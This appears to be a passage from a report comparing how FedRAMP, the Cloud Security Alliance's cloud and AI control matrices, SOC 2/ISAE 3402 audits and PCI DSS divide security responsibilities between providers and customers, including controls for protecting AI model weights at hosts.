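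### Customer responsibilities in FedRAMP's files

For each Rev5 control, FedRAMP requires the Security Decision Record to include the values that fill in the control's blanks, one of five implementation statuses, a summary of the mechanisms, and the evidence from the provider's and the assessor's checks. The rules do not require a field for customer responsibilities. They do not specify whether the schema has an optional one, but a provider can add its own.

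| Information | OSCAL security plan | Required in the Security Decision Record |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer may inherit | `provided` | No |
| What the customer must do | `responsibility` | No |
| What the provider itself inherits | `inherited`, with an identifier | Yes, within a summary |
| Blanks filled in by the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Independent assessor's checks | In separate assessment files | Yes |

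An optional field is of little use to an agency with 30 providers. One provider might add a list called "customer duties" and another might put "tenant actions" under each control, so the agency's software would need separate instructions for each provider. OSCAL permits an agency to write `inherited` and `satisfied` entries without the provider's identifiers, but a program then has nothing to compare them with.

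### Adoption, cost and the choice of format

There is little evidence on how widely these formats are used. Agencies can buy software that handles OSCAL, such as ServiceNow's tool for importing and exporting security plans, assessment results and other OSCAL files. In its March notice, FedRAMP counts more than 500 Rev5 services but doesn't say how many have OSCAL packages. FedRAMP's own format is very new. According to its changelog, FedRAMP (2026) released the schemas on 24 June, corrected them on 14 July and released a tool for checking files against them a day later. It announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the moderate level, on 2 November.

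The best account of the work involved comes from one participant, Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*. He led several submissions to the first 20x pilot and needed one or two full-time engineers. He estimates that a typical Rev5 security plan runs to 800 to 1,000 pages or more. His figures do not show how much work 20x saves, because his company built on earlier audits and used AI tools, and he gives no staff count for a comparable Rev5 application. The saving he describes comes mostly from writing less prose and collecting evidence automatically. A provider that converted an 800-page plan to OSCAL without shortening it would still have to write and maintain all that text.

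FedRAMP has declined to build conversion tools itself. It estimates that doing so would take several years and at least three to five times its current budget. It expects outside groups such as the OSCAL Foundation to supply templates, which moves the cost to providers and their software vendors.

OSCAL is the better format for allocation because it records both sides of a shared control and lets a program check that the two sides match. It also lets a provider describe a control once and reuse the description for several frameworks. These benefits depend on both parties writing detailed statements and keeping the identifiers stable, since otherwise the links between their statements soon become unreliable.

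FedRAMP's approach does more to address controls that exist only on paper. A 20x provider at Class C must have at least two automated methods of checking each Key Security Indicator, and at least six months of results. In the example, a daily count of the records that reached the archive would be more useful than a correctly linked statement that the copying job exists. But the automated checks cover only the provider's service, which does not include the customer's archive.

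The 20x indicators also leave less room for inheritance. Teuscher reports that FedRAMP did not design any of the pilot's 51 requirements to be inherited in full, and that its list of related NIST controls omitted physical protection. A software provider therefore has less to write. But an agency that wants to know who is responsible for physical protection must look in the infrastructure provider's package, because the software provider no longer has to include that information in its own record.

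An agency can still ask a provider for a list of its duties in OSCAL. Under the May preview, the agency would have to notify FedRAMP whenever it requested more material than FedRAMP requires.

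## The Cloud Security Alliance's matrices for cloud and AI services

FedRAMP's customer responsibility matrix describes one provider's service for federal agencies, whereas any provider or customer can use the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a list of controls and their typical owners. The Alliance introduced the CCM in 2010. Version 4.1, the 2026 edition, has 207 controls in 17 domains, such as encryption, data-centre security and supply chain management. Eleven of the controls are new, including one on supply chain risk policy and one on listing the components of a service (Skoutaris, 2025, *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*).

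The companion Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) turns the controls into 283 yes-or-no questions for the provider. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that this saves customers from repeating the same evaluation. Providers can submit their answers to the Alliance's STAR registry. At Level 1, providers assess themselves, and those that want stronger evidence can then seek a certification or attestation.

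### Controls on dividing responsibility

Like most responsibility matrices, the CCM divides responsibility for controls, but it also contains six controls that require organisations to make such a division. The Alliance calls the division the Shared Security Responsibility Model. In version 4.0, the six controls came first in the supply chain domain.

| Number in version 4.0 | Subject | What the organisation must do |
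|---|---|---|
| STA-01 | Policy and procedures | Have a policy for dividing responsibilities |
| STA-02 | Supply chain | Apply the division throughout the supply chain |
| STA-03 | Guidance | Explain the division to customers |
| STA-04 | Control ownership | State who owns each control |
| STA-05 | Documentation review | Review the documents for the cloud services it uses |
| STA-06 | Control implementation | Carry out and check its own part |

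The control numbers have probably changed in version 4.1. The Alliance's AI matrix incorporates that version, and its STA-01 is the new control on supply chain risk policy. If the six older controls each moved down one place, control ownership is now STA-05, and a contract that cites "STA-04" without a version number could refer to the wrong duty.

The CCM marks typical ownership with four labels, in which CSP means the cloud service provider and CSC the cloud service customer:

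- CSP-Owned: the provider implements the control.
- CSC-Owned: the customer implements it.
- Shared (Independent): each party implements the control separately.
- Shared (Dependent): each party has its own part, and the parts rely on each other.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM Enterprise Risk Management Controls* classes all eight controls in the governance and risk domain as independent. A provider can run its own risk programme whether or not its customers have one. The Alliance's *Implementing CCM Supply Chain Management Controls* classes STA-02, STA-05 and STA-06 as dependent, because the parties must agree on their roles before either can monitor its own part. A customer can't review a division of responsibilities that the provider has never written down, so the Alliance expects the provider, which controls the environment, to explain it.

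Morozumi (2024), in *Question of CCC-03 in the CCM V4 Implementation Guidelines*, pointed out that the Alliance had marked one change-management control only "Shared". The Alliance confirmed that the label should have been "Shared (Independent)". Readers could not have known from the shorter label whether the control required any coordination with the other party.

### Network security under three types of service

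One CCM control requires organisations to monitor, encrypt and restrict network connections between their systems. *The Customer's Responsibility in the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, breaks network work into smaller duties and shows how their owners change, using ISACA's own labels.

| Duty | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
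| Network management overall | Shared | Provider | Provider |
| Network security and configuration | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Cables and other components | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Network monitoring | Provider | Provider | Provider |

For infrastructure services, ISACA labels network management as shared, although each of the three duties under it has a single owner. Neither of the Alliance's two kinds of sharing describes this arrangement well. An engineer would need to read the rows for the individual duties to see who owns each one.

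The monitoring row also gives infrastructure customers too little responsibility. ISACA includes monitoring for attempted intrusions in this row and assigns it to the provider. But NSA warns about customers' own mistakes, and a customer that left a database open to the internet and relied on the row might wait for an alert that the provider had no duty to send.

### Why typical owners change

The Cloud Security Alliance describes the control owners in its matrices as "typical" because it thinks nobody can identify one exact division of responsibility for every cloud product, as it argued in its panel on shared responsibility. The labels are therefore a working group's judgement, and the group has revised them.

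In April 2025, Morozumi (2025), a director of the Alliance's Japan chapter, compared version 4.0.10 with the latest release in *Question about Ownership change from 4.0.10 to 4.0.13*. He found that many controls had changed from CSC-Owned to CSP-Owned or Shared, and could find no explanation in the change log. He withdrew the question three days later, but Skoutaris, who manages the matrix, still replied that the Alliance had changed the labels in version 4.0.12 to match new implementation guidelines and had recorded the details in the change log.

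The number of controls stayed at 197, according to Plerion's *SSRM Control Ownership*, a vendor's page on version 4.0.10, and the Cloud Security Alliance's 2024 announcement of the guidelines for version 4.0.12. The Alliance based those guidelines on its members' experience of providing and using cloud services. The revision was probably an improvement, but a customer that had copied the older labels into its own plan would still list itself as the owner of work that the Alliance now says is typically the provider's or shared.

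The same announcement encourages customers to turn the guidance into contract provisions. One control, CCC-05, already requires service agreements to limit changes that directly affect a customer's environment to those the customer has explicitly authorised. The version 4.0 guidance, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CCC-05*, recommends a written change management agreement in which each party acknowledges its responsibility. For most other controls, the parties have to decide whether to make the responsibility label binding.

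### Five roles in the AI Controls Matrix

Most AI services involve more than two parties. A hospital might use one company's diagnostic tool, which runs on a second company's model, hosted by a third. The Alliance published the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025 to cover such chains, and released version 1.1 in June 2026. The AICM has 247 controls in 18 domains and a 320-question version of the questionnaire. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a superset of CCM 4.1, so 40 of the 247 controls are additions. Thirteen of those 40 form a new domain, Model Security.

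The AICM has five roles, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines. The last column applies them to frontier models.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | A frontier developer |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | The host of the developer's weights |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that integrates and governs models | A cloud company's marketplace for models |
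| Application provider | Builds products on top of models | The maker of the diagnostic tool |
| AI customer | Uses the resulting service | The hospital |

A frontier developer that rents computers is the host's customer, but in the AICM it is a model provider. The AICM uses "AI customer" for an organisation at the end of the supply chain. A company can have several roles. A cloud company that stores a developer's weights and sells access to the model through its own platform is both a cloud service provider and an orchestrated service provider, and needs to follow the guidance for both.

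### Controls that cover weights

Bregkou lists protecting model weights as one purpose of the Model Security domain, but none of the domain's 13 control statements contains the word "weights". The five closest statements deal with model files or the machines that serve them.

One of these, MDS-02, requires organisations to scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each step of the service and whenever the files change hands. The table shows how the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* divides the work for the other four. A dash means the guidelines assign the role no part.

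| Control | Model provider | Orchestrated service provider | Application provider | AI customer | Cloud service provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-08, integrity checks | Creates, records and compares checksums | Compares checksums | Compares checksums | – | – |
| MDS-09, signing | Verifies signatures | Verifies signatures | Verifies signatures | – | Verifies signatures |
| MDS-11, model failure | Sets service levels | Sets service levels; arranges backup models | Sets service levels; arranges backup models | Sets service levels | Sets service levels |
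| MDS-13, secure format | Saves files in a secure format | Checks files before loading them | Checks files before loading them | – | – |

These controls help people who rely on a model that an attacker might tamper with, but none is mainly about theft. A checksum is a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A signature shows who produced the file and that it is intact. Copying a file does not change it, so after a theft the original's checksum still matches and its signature is still valid. Secure formats protect whoever loads the model from hidden malicious code, and the control on model failure is about keeping the service running. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret needs other controls in the matrix.

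The guidance for model providers on I&S-01, the policy control for infrastructure security, calls for encrypting model weights and guarding against model extraction. For another control, which covers moving models between cloud platforms, the Alliance recommends that developers log access during every move. It also recommends that a developer's incident plan treat model theft as its own category. A hosting contract should specify whether and how the developer can retrieve its weights when the contract ends, how long they remain available, and how the host will delete its copies and confirm the deletion.

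Developers can also search by threat. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists model theft as one of nine threat categories the Alliance has used to analyse the controls. Sorting the spreadsheet by that category should produce a more useful list than the Model Security domain.

Some of the guidance assigns developers work they cannot do on rented machines. For example, under I&S-04, model providers should secure the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones. If a developer rents virtual machines, the host runs the hypervisor, and the developer can only ask for evidence that the host has secured it.

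### What the host must show an auditor

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* gives the host more duties than the table above suggests. Under MDS-02, auditors examine how the host encrypts stored model files, limits and logs access to them, transfers them and backs them up. These checks are directly relevant to theft, although the control itself only requires scanning. Under MDS-08, the host must be able to detect unauthorised changes to stored models, even though the guidance for model providers leaves the host out of the group that compares checksums. Under MDS-11, auditors check that the host's backup arrangements don't make theft easier, which matters because each extra copy of the weights also has to be guarded.

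Controls from other domains fill in more of the host's part. Auditors check:

- that the host's retention rules cover checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and that it deletes data in a verifiable way;
- that it has a procedure for police and government demands for stored models;
- that customers can see the logs of how encryption keys are used;
- that it regularly shares logs of physical access to its buildings with customers.

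The last two would give a developer evidence that many cloud customers lack, including those using AWS-owned keys.

The Model Security controls still leave gaps. They cover storing, moving and loading files, but none mentions weights in a chip's memory while the model is running. The domain also sets no standard for how strong the protection must be, so a host might pass with safeguards that would stop an ordinary criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. In the domain's guidance for auditing cloud providers, the word "weight" appears only under MDS-12, on open models, whose weights are already public.

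Some of the auditing guidance also contains mistakes. LOG-16 requires organisations to log what a model produces, but its auditing instructions are about synchronising clocks and seem to belong to another control. An auditor who followed them could approve a host without checking any output logs.

### Voluntary adoption and self-assessment

No law or regulator backs either matrix. Organisations adopt them voluntarily, and a false answer or neglected control has legal consequences only if a contract or some other rule imposes them. In the AI registry, as in the cloud one, an organisation submits its own answers at Level 1, while Level 2 requires a third-party audit. A host's Level 1 entry is therefore its own claim about its security. It may be a good starting point for a developer's questions, but it would be weak evidence for entrusting the host with weights worth billions of dollars.

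Audits have a narrower weakness in that they can miss gaps between providers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) recommends that model, application and orchestrated service providers each have an independent assessment at least once a year, covering the parts under their own responsibility. A developer and a host could both pass while each assumed that the other was monitoring for large outbound data transfers. The Alliance does address this problem for AI customers. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) directs auditors to confirm that a customer is not relying solely on its providers' audits and to consider how the customer applies the shared responsibility model. Several of the agencies that GAO examined would have struggled in such an audit.

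Catteddu argues that organisations are at different stages with AI, so the Alliance keeps the scheme voluntary and offers them a pledge first, then the controls, and certification last. Keeping the matrix general, so that it favours no vendor, also lets customers compare competing providers on the same terms. Bregkou argues for combining cloud and AI controls because AI frameworks often leave out the infrastructure. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no equivalent for 104 of the AICM's controls. It deliberately leaves 97 of those, including physical security, to other standards, and the omitted controls are among the most important for protecting weights.

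These arguments are convincing for ordinary cloud services, where a provider may have thousands of customers and can't negotiate a matrix with each. They are weaker for frontier models, because few companies train them, the hosting contracts are very large, and a developer has far more bargaining power than the smaller agencies in GAO's audit. Such a developer can use the AICM as a checklist and negotiate who owns each control.

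The Alliance is also preparing an annex to the AICM on catastrophic risks. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to turn risk scenarios into auditable controls between June and September 2026, develop ways to validate them by December, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027, and publish the first registry entries in the second half. The plan that THE Journal described in May contained no control text, so developers could not tell from it whether the annex would cover the theft of weights.

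## SOC 2 and ISAE 3402: controls the auditor assumes the customer performs

A provider that wants to offer stronger evidence than a self-assessment can pay an accounting firm to examine its controls, then give the report to all its customers. But the auditor examines only the provider's controls and assumes that customers perform theirs.

### What the reports cover and who reads them

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) runs a family of such reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC). AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes them as a way for accountants to help organisations assess the risks of outsourcing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote ISAE 3402, an international standard for similar reports.

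ISAE 3402 applies only to controls that could affect customers' financial reporting, so its closest American equivalent is SOC 1. AICPA's *Introduction and Background* (2017), a chapter of its SOC 1 guide, gives the example of a company that processes medical claims for employers. The employers put the claims figures in their accounts, so their auditors need to know whether the figures are reliable. The chapter also sets out who may use each American report, and IAASB's *Staff Overview* names the readers of an ISAE 3402 report.

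| Report | Subject | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | The provider's management, customers and customers' auditors |
| ISAE 3402 | Same as SOC 1 | Customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | People who understand the service and the controls it requires of customers |
| SOC 3 | Same as SOC 2, without the system description or test results | Anyone |

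A developer choosing a host for its weights would want a SOC 2 report. A SOC 3 report is easier to obtain, but it leaves out the system description, where the provider lists the controls it expects customers to perform.

The provider writes the system description and signs a statement about the description's accuracy and the quality of the controls. An auditor hired by the provider then gives an opinion on both. For SOC 2, providers and auditors use the same benchmarks, AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025). Under ISAE 3402, the provider usually states its own control objectives, and the auditor must judge whether they are reasonable.

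### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

A Type 1 report covers the design of the provider's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. Suppose a provider promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the provider has put a suitable procedure in place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also sample people who left during the year and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts were closed.

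A Type 2 report ordinarily covers at least six months, according to ISAE 3402 as published in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). Auditors cannot use the previous year's good results as a reason to test less. If they find a serious problem, they qualify their opinion. In one of the standard's sample reports, a provider claims to protect its system with passwords, but the auditor finds that only two of four applications use them.

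The auditor has no duty to check the controls after signing the report. Providers sometimes cover the time since then with a "bridge letter", in which their own management states whether anything has changed. Schramek (2024), who ran a US Treasury centre that provides accounting services to other agencies, wrote in one such letter that he knew of no material changes as of 16 October 2024. He also told customers to assess the centre's controls together with their own. Customers had only the centre's own statement about that date until the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Report on the Description of the Administrative Resource Center Shared Services System* (2026) provided an auditor's opinion covering July 2024 to June 2025.

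### Complementary user entity controls

A complementary user entity control (CUEC) is a control that the provider, when designing its service, assumed customers would carry out. Under ISAE 3402, the provider must identify in its description any CUEC that is necessary to achieve its stated objectives. Linford & Co, an audit firm, gives the example of a company that stores files in Dropbox and must remove former employees' access. The firm advises customers to perform their CUECs consistently throughout the period for which they rely on a report.

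A list of CUECs can be shorter than a full responsibility matrix because its contents depend on how the provider words its objectives. If the objective is "only authorised people can open customer files", the provider needs customers to report when staff leave and should list that as a CUEC. If the objective is "we close accounts within a day of a customer's request", the provider can meet it alone and may no longer have to list that duty, although customers still have to send the requests.

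The auditor checks that the provider has adequately described the complementary user entity controls (CUECs) but does not test whether any customer performs them. ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to state this in the report and to add that the provider can achieve the objectives only if the customers' controls also work.

American SOC 2 reports contain a similar condition. In the software company Mango's report for the year to November 2025, management asserted that the company's controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments if its customers' and subcontractors' complementary controls also worked (Mango, 2026). Management at ANS, a British cloud company, used almost identical wording (ANS, 2025).

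The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let *P*, *C* and *S* mean that the provider's, customer's and subcontractor's controls work, and let *O* mean that the provider meets its objective. The auditor tests *P* and, if the tests go well, supports this conclusion:

(*C* and *S*) → *O*

If a customer neglects its control, *C* is false and the auditor's conclusion gives no assurance of *O*. The auditor has made no mistake, and the provider can keep its clean report.

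The objective *O* can also be weaker than a customer expects, because a SOC 2 auditor applies AICPA's criteria to judge whether the provider met its own service commitments and system requirements. As with the Cloud Security Alliance's AI matrix, passing does not show how strong an attacker the safeguards would stop. A developer worried about particular attackers would have to compare the provider's commitments with them.

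### The carve-out and inclusive methods

Providers often have subcontractors of their own, which auditors call "subservice organisations". A provider can deal with them in its report in two ways.

| | Carve-out method | Inclusive method |
|---|---|---|
| Provider describes the subcontractor's services | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's description includes the subcontractor's controls | No | Yes |
| Auditor's work extends to those controls | No | Yes |

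Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that a provider using the carve-out method must still describe the types of controls it expects its subcontractor to have. These are called complementary subservice organisation controls, and are the subcontractor's counterpart to CUECs. ISAE 3402 defines CUECs but has no equivalent term for subcontractors' controls.

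A reader may learn little about a subcontractor from a SOC 2 report. The travel company ATPI, for example, rents hosting from Microsoft Azure and buys software and platform services from TripStax. ATPI's report (2025) describes the types of controls it assumes the two companies have, but does not disclose their actual controls. A customer that wants to know whether Microsoft performs those controls needs evidence from Microsoft.

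Under the carve-out method, the provider must still supervise its subcontractor. An ISAE 3402 audit includes the provider's controls for monitoring the subcontractor, and these may consist of reviewing the subcontractor's own audit report. The auditor may therefore confirm that the provider's staff read a report about a data centre, but not examine the data centre itself.

Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a compliance software vendor's help page, says the inclusive method is "not commonly used" but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the method would require a large cloud company to open its controls to the auditors of thousands of software companies, when it could instead give all of them one report of its own.

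If an AI developer's SOC 2 report uses the carve-out method for its hosting provider, the report could contain a clean opinion on the developer's staff and software but no tests of security at the building where the weights are kept.

### An example with three parties

Suppose a hospital stores patient records with a software company, which runs its service on a public cloud. The software company's objective is that only authorised people can reach the records. To meet it, all three organisations must remove access from people who leave. The software company's report uses the carve-out method.

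| Who leaves | Who must remove their access | How the software company's report classes the control | Does the software company's auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Hospital | CUEC | No |
| A software engineer | Software company | The provider's own control | Yes |
| A data-centre technician | Cloud company | Complementary subservice organisation control | No |

The auditor samples 25 engineers who left the software company during the year, finds that the company closed all their accounts within a day, and gives a clean opinion. In March, a nurse leaves the hospital and nobody tells its IT department, so she can still open patient records in May. The auditor's opinion is still correct because it assumes that the hospital removes access for its own staff.

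The cloud company's report also covers the engineer's access. The software company is the customer in that report, so closing its engineers' cloud accounts is a complementary user entity control (CUEC). The cloud company's auditor does not test whether the software company closes those accounts, but the software company's own auditor can.

A person can also keep access after leaving a job, even when everyone follows the written procedure. Suppose the hospital disables another nurse's account promptly, but the software checks the hospital's staff directory only at login and keeps sessions open for 12 hours. The nurse can keep reading records until the session ends. To find this gap, someone has to compare the hospital's procedure with the software's settings.

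After reading the reports, the hospital still has to assign each CUEC to a staff member and test that the person performs it. It should also check that the software company's report covers the right dates and the product the hospital uses, and ask for evidence about the cloud company's controls.

The software company has to perform the complementary user entity controls (CUECs) in the cloud company's report. It also has to compare the controls it assumed the cloud company had with those that the cloud company's auditor tested. If it assumed that the cloud company removes technicians' access within a day, but the auditor tested a limit of a week, both companies can receive clean reports even though the assumption is wrong.

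If the service affects the hospital's accounts, the hospital's financial auditor also has checks to make. *AI 18*, guidance from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, advises that a customer's auditor may need to consider controls at both the provider and its subcontractor. The auditor would also have to test the hospital's own controls before relying on them.

### Whether customers perform their controls

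The US Defense Department has had trouble getting customers to perform these controls. Some of its agencies provide payroll, accounting and other services to the rest of the department. In fiscal year 2024, eight of these agencies served about 85 customers and underwent 27 SOC 1 examinations, according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025).

Officials told GAO that a customer's auditor may be unable to rely even on a clean SOC 1 report, mainly because customers fail to implement the CUECs. Since 2019, the department's auditor has reported its use of these providers as a material weakness (a serious flaw in financial controls), partly because customers were not monitoring their providers or implementing CUECs.

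In December 2024, 43% of the customers had a process for monitoring their providers. The department expected the other 57% to have one by the end of fiscal year 2025. It also requires every customer to submit a twice-yearly summary of how it tested its CUECs. The Department of Defense's *Other Information*, part of its annual financial report, still listed the weakness for fiscal year 2025.

The 43% is the department's own figure. It counts customers with a monitoring process, which is easier to have than working CUECs. The department has also never received a clean audit opinion on its financial statements, so private companies may do better. But its customers and providers belong to the same organisation, so a hospital using a large cloud company would probably find it harder to get information than the department's customers do.

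Auditors found failures in the providers' own controls. In 2020, one provider had not removed people's system access promptly. It had fixed this by 2021, but the auditor then found that it had documented access changes incorrectly and reviewed access inconsistently. Customers' failures can also affect a provider's report. Officials at one provider told GAO that they could not get a clean opinion partly because customers had not supplied documents to support accounting adjustments.

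### FedRAMP's use of SOC 2 reports

Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP lets a provider apply for Class A, the lowest of its four certification classes, with a SOC 2 Type 2 examination completed in the past 12 months. The provider must supply the complete report, any bridge letter, proof of the audit engagement and an estimated schedule for the next report. It can also choose to have a FedRAMP-recognised assessor check its package before it applies.

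The provider must also meet some of FedRAMP's own requirements, such as logging changes and restricting network traffic. FedRAMP wants a summary detailed enough that reviewers don't have to search the audit report, and warns that writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful".

Because the provider must hand over the complete report, agencies should receive its list of CUECs. New FedRAMP packages have no customer responsibility matrix, so for a Class A service this list may be the fullest written account of what the agency must do. FedRAMP's rule on accepted reports does not require the inclusive method, so the provider's report may carve out its cloud host. If it does, the agency will need separate evidence about the host's controls.

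## PCI DSS version 4: a matrix that the provider must support

A SOC 2 auditor assumes that customers perform their complementary user entity controls. PCI DSS instead requires customers to account for their controls in their own assessments, and requires providers to tell them which controls those are.

### The standard and the contracts behind it

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits payment card data, or could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa created in 2006, writes the standard. The current version, 4.0.1, is the Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). It has 12 principal requirements, on subjects from network security to staff policies, each divided into numbered sub-requirements with tests for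 an assessor to carry out. The Council asked for comments on this version between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), so a revision may follow.

The Council leaves it to the card brands and to acquirers, the banks and other companies that handle card payments for merchants, to decide who must comply. A shop that wants to take cards signs a contract with an acquirer, which has agreed to follow the brands' rules. Rescana, a security vendor, says the standard is enforced through "card-brand rules and acquirer contracts rather than a regulator".

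A cloud company that hosts the shop's website may have no contract with the shop's acquirer. The Council therefore specifies what customers must do about their providers in requirement 12.8, and what providers must do for their customers in requirement 12.9.

### What the customer must record

| Requirement | The customer's duty |
|---|---|
| 12.8.1 | List every provider that receives card data or could affect its security, and describe each service |
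| 12.8.2 | Keep written agreements in which providers acknowledge their responsibility for card data |
| 12.8.3 | Follow a set process for choosing providers, including checks before signing |
| 12.8.4 | Check each provider's compliance status at least every 12 months |
| 12.8.5 | Record which requirements each provider manages, which the customer manages and which they share |

The list should include large cloud companies. AWS's *Third-party service provider (TPSP) risk management and shared responsibility* tells customers to put AWS on it.

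Requirement 12.8.5 describes the contents of a responsibility matrix, though the Council suggests the matrix as only one way to keep the record. The Council also asks for more detail than the word "shared" gives. The customer should know how the parties divide a requirement and who meets each part. Otherwise, the Council considers it "inevitable" that each party will think some duty belongs to the other, and perhaps nobody will perform it. In the Council's example, a cloud provider should specify which internet addresses it scans for vulnerabilities every quarter and which ones the customer must scan.

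To test 12.8.5, an assessor examines documents and interviews staff to confirm that the customer keeps the record. The test does not include checking that every row is right, but some errors will emerge elsewhere in the assessment. For example, if the record wrongly assigns an address to the provider, an assessor who asks for that address's scan results will find none.

Encryption keys also affect how responsibility is divided. Suppose a shop encrypts its backups and sends them to a storage company that neither holds nor manages the keys. The storage company can leave the encrypted data out of its PCI DSS scope, because responsibility generally stays with whoever can decrypt the data. But the storage company must still control access to the storage. The shop decides which of its staff may reach the backups, the storage company keeps everyone else out, and someone must review the storage company's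 access controls at least once a year.

### What the provider must supply

Under requirement 12.9.1, a provider must acknowledge in a written agreement with customers that it is responsible for the card data it holds, or for the security of card data that it could affect. This matches the agreement that the customer must keep under 12.8.2. A responsibility matrix does not meet the requirement unless it is part of a written agreement, and neither does a policy statement or a certificate of compliance.

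Requirement 12.9.2 covers information. When a customer asks, the provider must supply:

- its PCI DSS compliance status, which the customer needs for 12.8.4;
- a statement of which requirements are the provider's, which are the customer's and which they share, which the customer needs for 12.8.5.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v.4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024) clarifies that the second duty, documenting responsibilities, applies only if the provider's service meets some of the customer's requirements or may affect the security of the customer's card data. Most cloud services that a merchant uses for card payments would meet this condition.

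Earlier versions of the standard required less of providers. In June 2014, requirement 12.9 only supported the written acknowledgement in 12.8.2 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2014). *Third-Party Security Assurance* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2016) warned customers that the standard did not oblige a provider to account for every requirement, for example in a matrix. Customers already had to keep the record, but a provider could decline to help them fill it in.

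To test 12.9.2, the assessor only examines the provider's policies and procedures to verify that it has a process for answering such requests. A provider could therefore pass even if its matrix is poor.

### Extra duties of multi-tenant providers

Appendix A1 adds two groups of requirements for providers whose customers share servers, applications, databases or other resources. These providers include the large public clouds.

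The first group keeps customers apart. The provider must ensure that neither it nor any customer can enter another party's environment without authorisation. At least every six months, the provider must confirm the separation with a penetration test, in which testers try to break through it. The Council suggests setting up mock customer environments and trying to get from one into another.

The second group helps customers detect and investigate attacks. The provider must enable logging by default, tell each customer where its logs are and let only that customer review them. It must also support prompt forensic investigations and give customers a secure way to report incidents and weaknesses. The logging rule does not specifically mention records of encryption key use.

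Customers may also want to run their own penetration tests. Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that many providers used to refuse because of the risk to other customers. Since 31 March 2025, requirement 11.4.7 has required providers to either give customers access for testing or show that they have done comparable tests themselves.

Appendix A1 does not apply to companies that only rent out data-centre space, equipment and bandwidth. They can still be service providers under 12.8 and 12.9. Anyone drafting a rule that requires hosts to supply a matrix for frontier weights would need to specify whether it covers these companies.

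### Four rows of Google Cloud's matrix

Google Cloud's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Shared Responsibility Matrix* (2025) marks each requirement as the responsibility of Google, the customer or both. It also summarises what Google does and describes the customer's task separately for computing, networking, storage and security products. The four rows below concern network security controls, such as firewalls.

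| Requirement | Marked as | Customer's task | Google's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.8: protect the controls' configuration files and keep them consistent with the live settings | Google | None | Meets the requirement on its own production network |
| 1.2.4: keep an accurate diagram of how card data flows | Customer | Draw and maintain the diagram | None |
| 1.2.7: review the controls' settings at least every six months | Both | Review its virtual firewalls and other traffic filters | Runs compliant firewalls for its own network and products |
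| 1.3.2: allow only necessary outbound traffic | Both | Write firewall rules that deny everything else | Restricts traffic to what is necessary |

The first two rows are straightforward. A merchant can't inspect the configuration of Google's routers, so Google tells it to rely on the attestation from Google's assessor. Google doesn't know where a merchant's software sends card numbers, so only the merchant can draw the diagram. A footnote to the first row makes an exception for customers of Google Distributed Cloud connected, which runs outside Google's own data centres. These customers should demonstrate compliance with 1.2.8 themselves.

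The shared rows need more care. Under 1.2.7, Google marks the storage column "Not Applicable", but in the computing and networking columns it tells customers to include storage buckets in their reviews. A team that used only storage products and read only its own column would miss that instruction. Google also calls the customer's reviews "bi-annual", which some readers take to mean every two years, though the requirement beside it is clear.

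Under requirement 1.3.2, Google says it restricts inbound and outbound traffic to what is necessary. This presumably refers to Google's own network, since the customer has to write the rules for its virtual machines. A merchant that read only Google's summary might think Google would stop stolen card numbers from leaving the merchant's server. The Cloud Security Alliance would call this an independent shared control, because each party filters its own traffic.

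Google specifies that if a requirement is missing from its matrix, Google is not performing it for the customer. Esri's FedRAMP matrix left the meaning of a missing requirement unclear.

Responsibility for a requirement can also change with the product. Requirement 10.6 covers consistent time settings, which investigators need to compare logs from several machines. AWS says it takes over this duty when a customer moves to a managed service in which the customer runs no operating system.

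### Why a provider's compliance does not transfer

The Council states repeatedly that using a compliant provider does not make a customer compliant. An online shop could rent servers from Google, whose assessor found no faults, and then leave its payment database open to the internet. Google would still meet its own requirements, but the shop would fail requirement 1.3.1, on inbound traffic, because the shop was responsible for writing the firewall rules.

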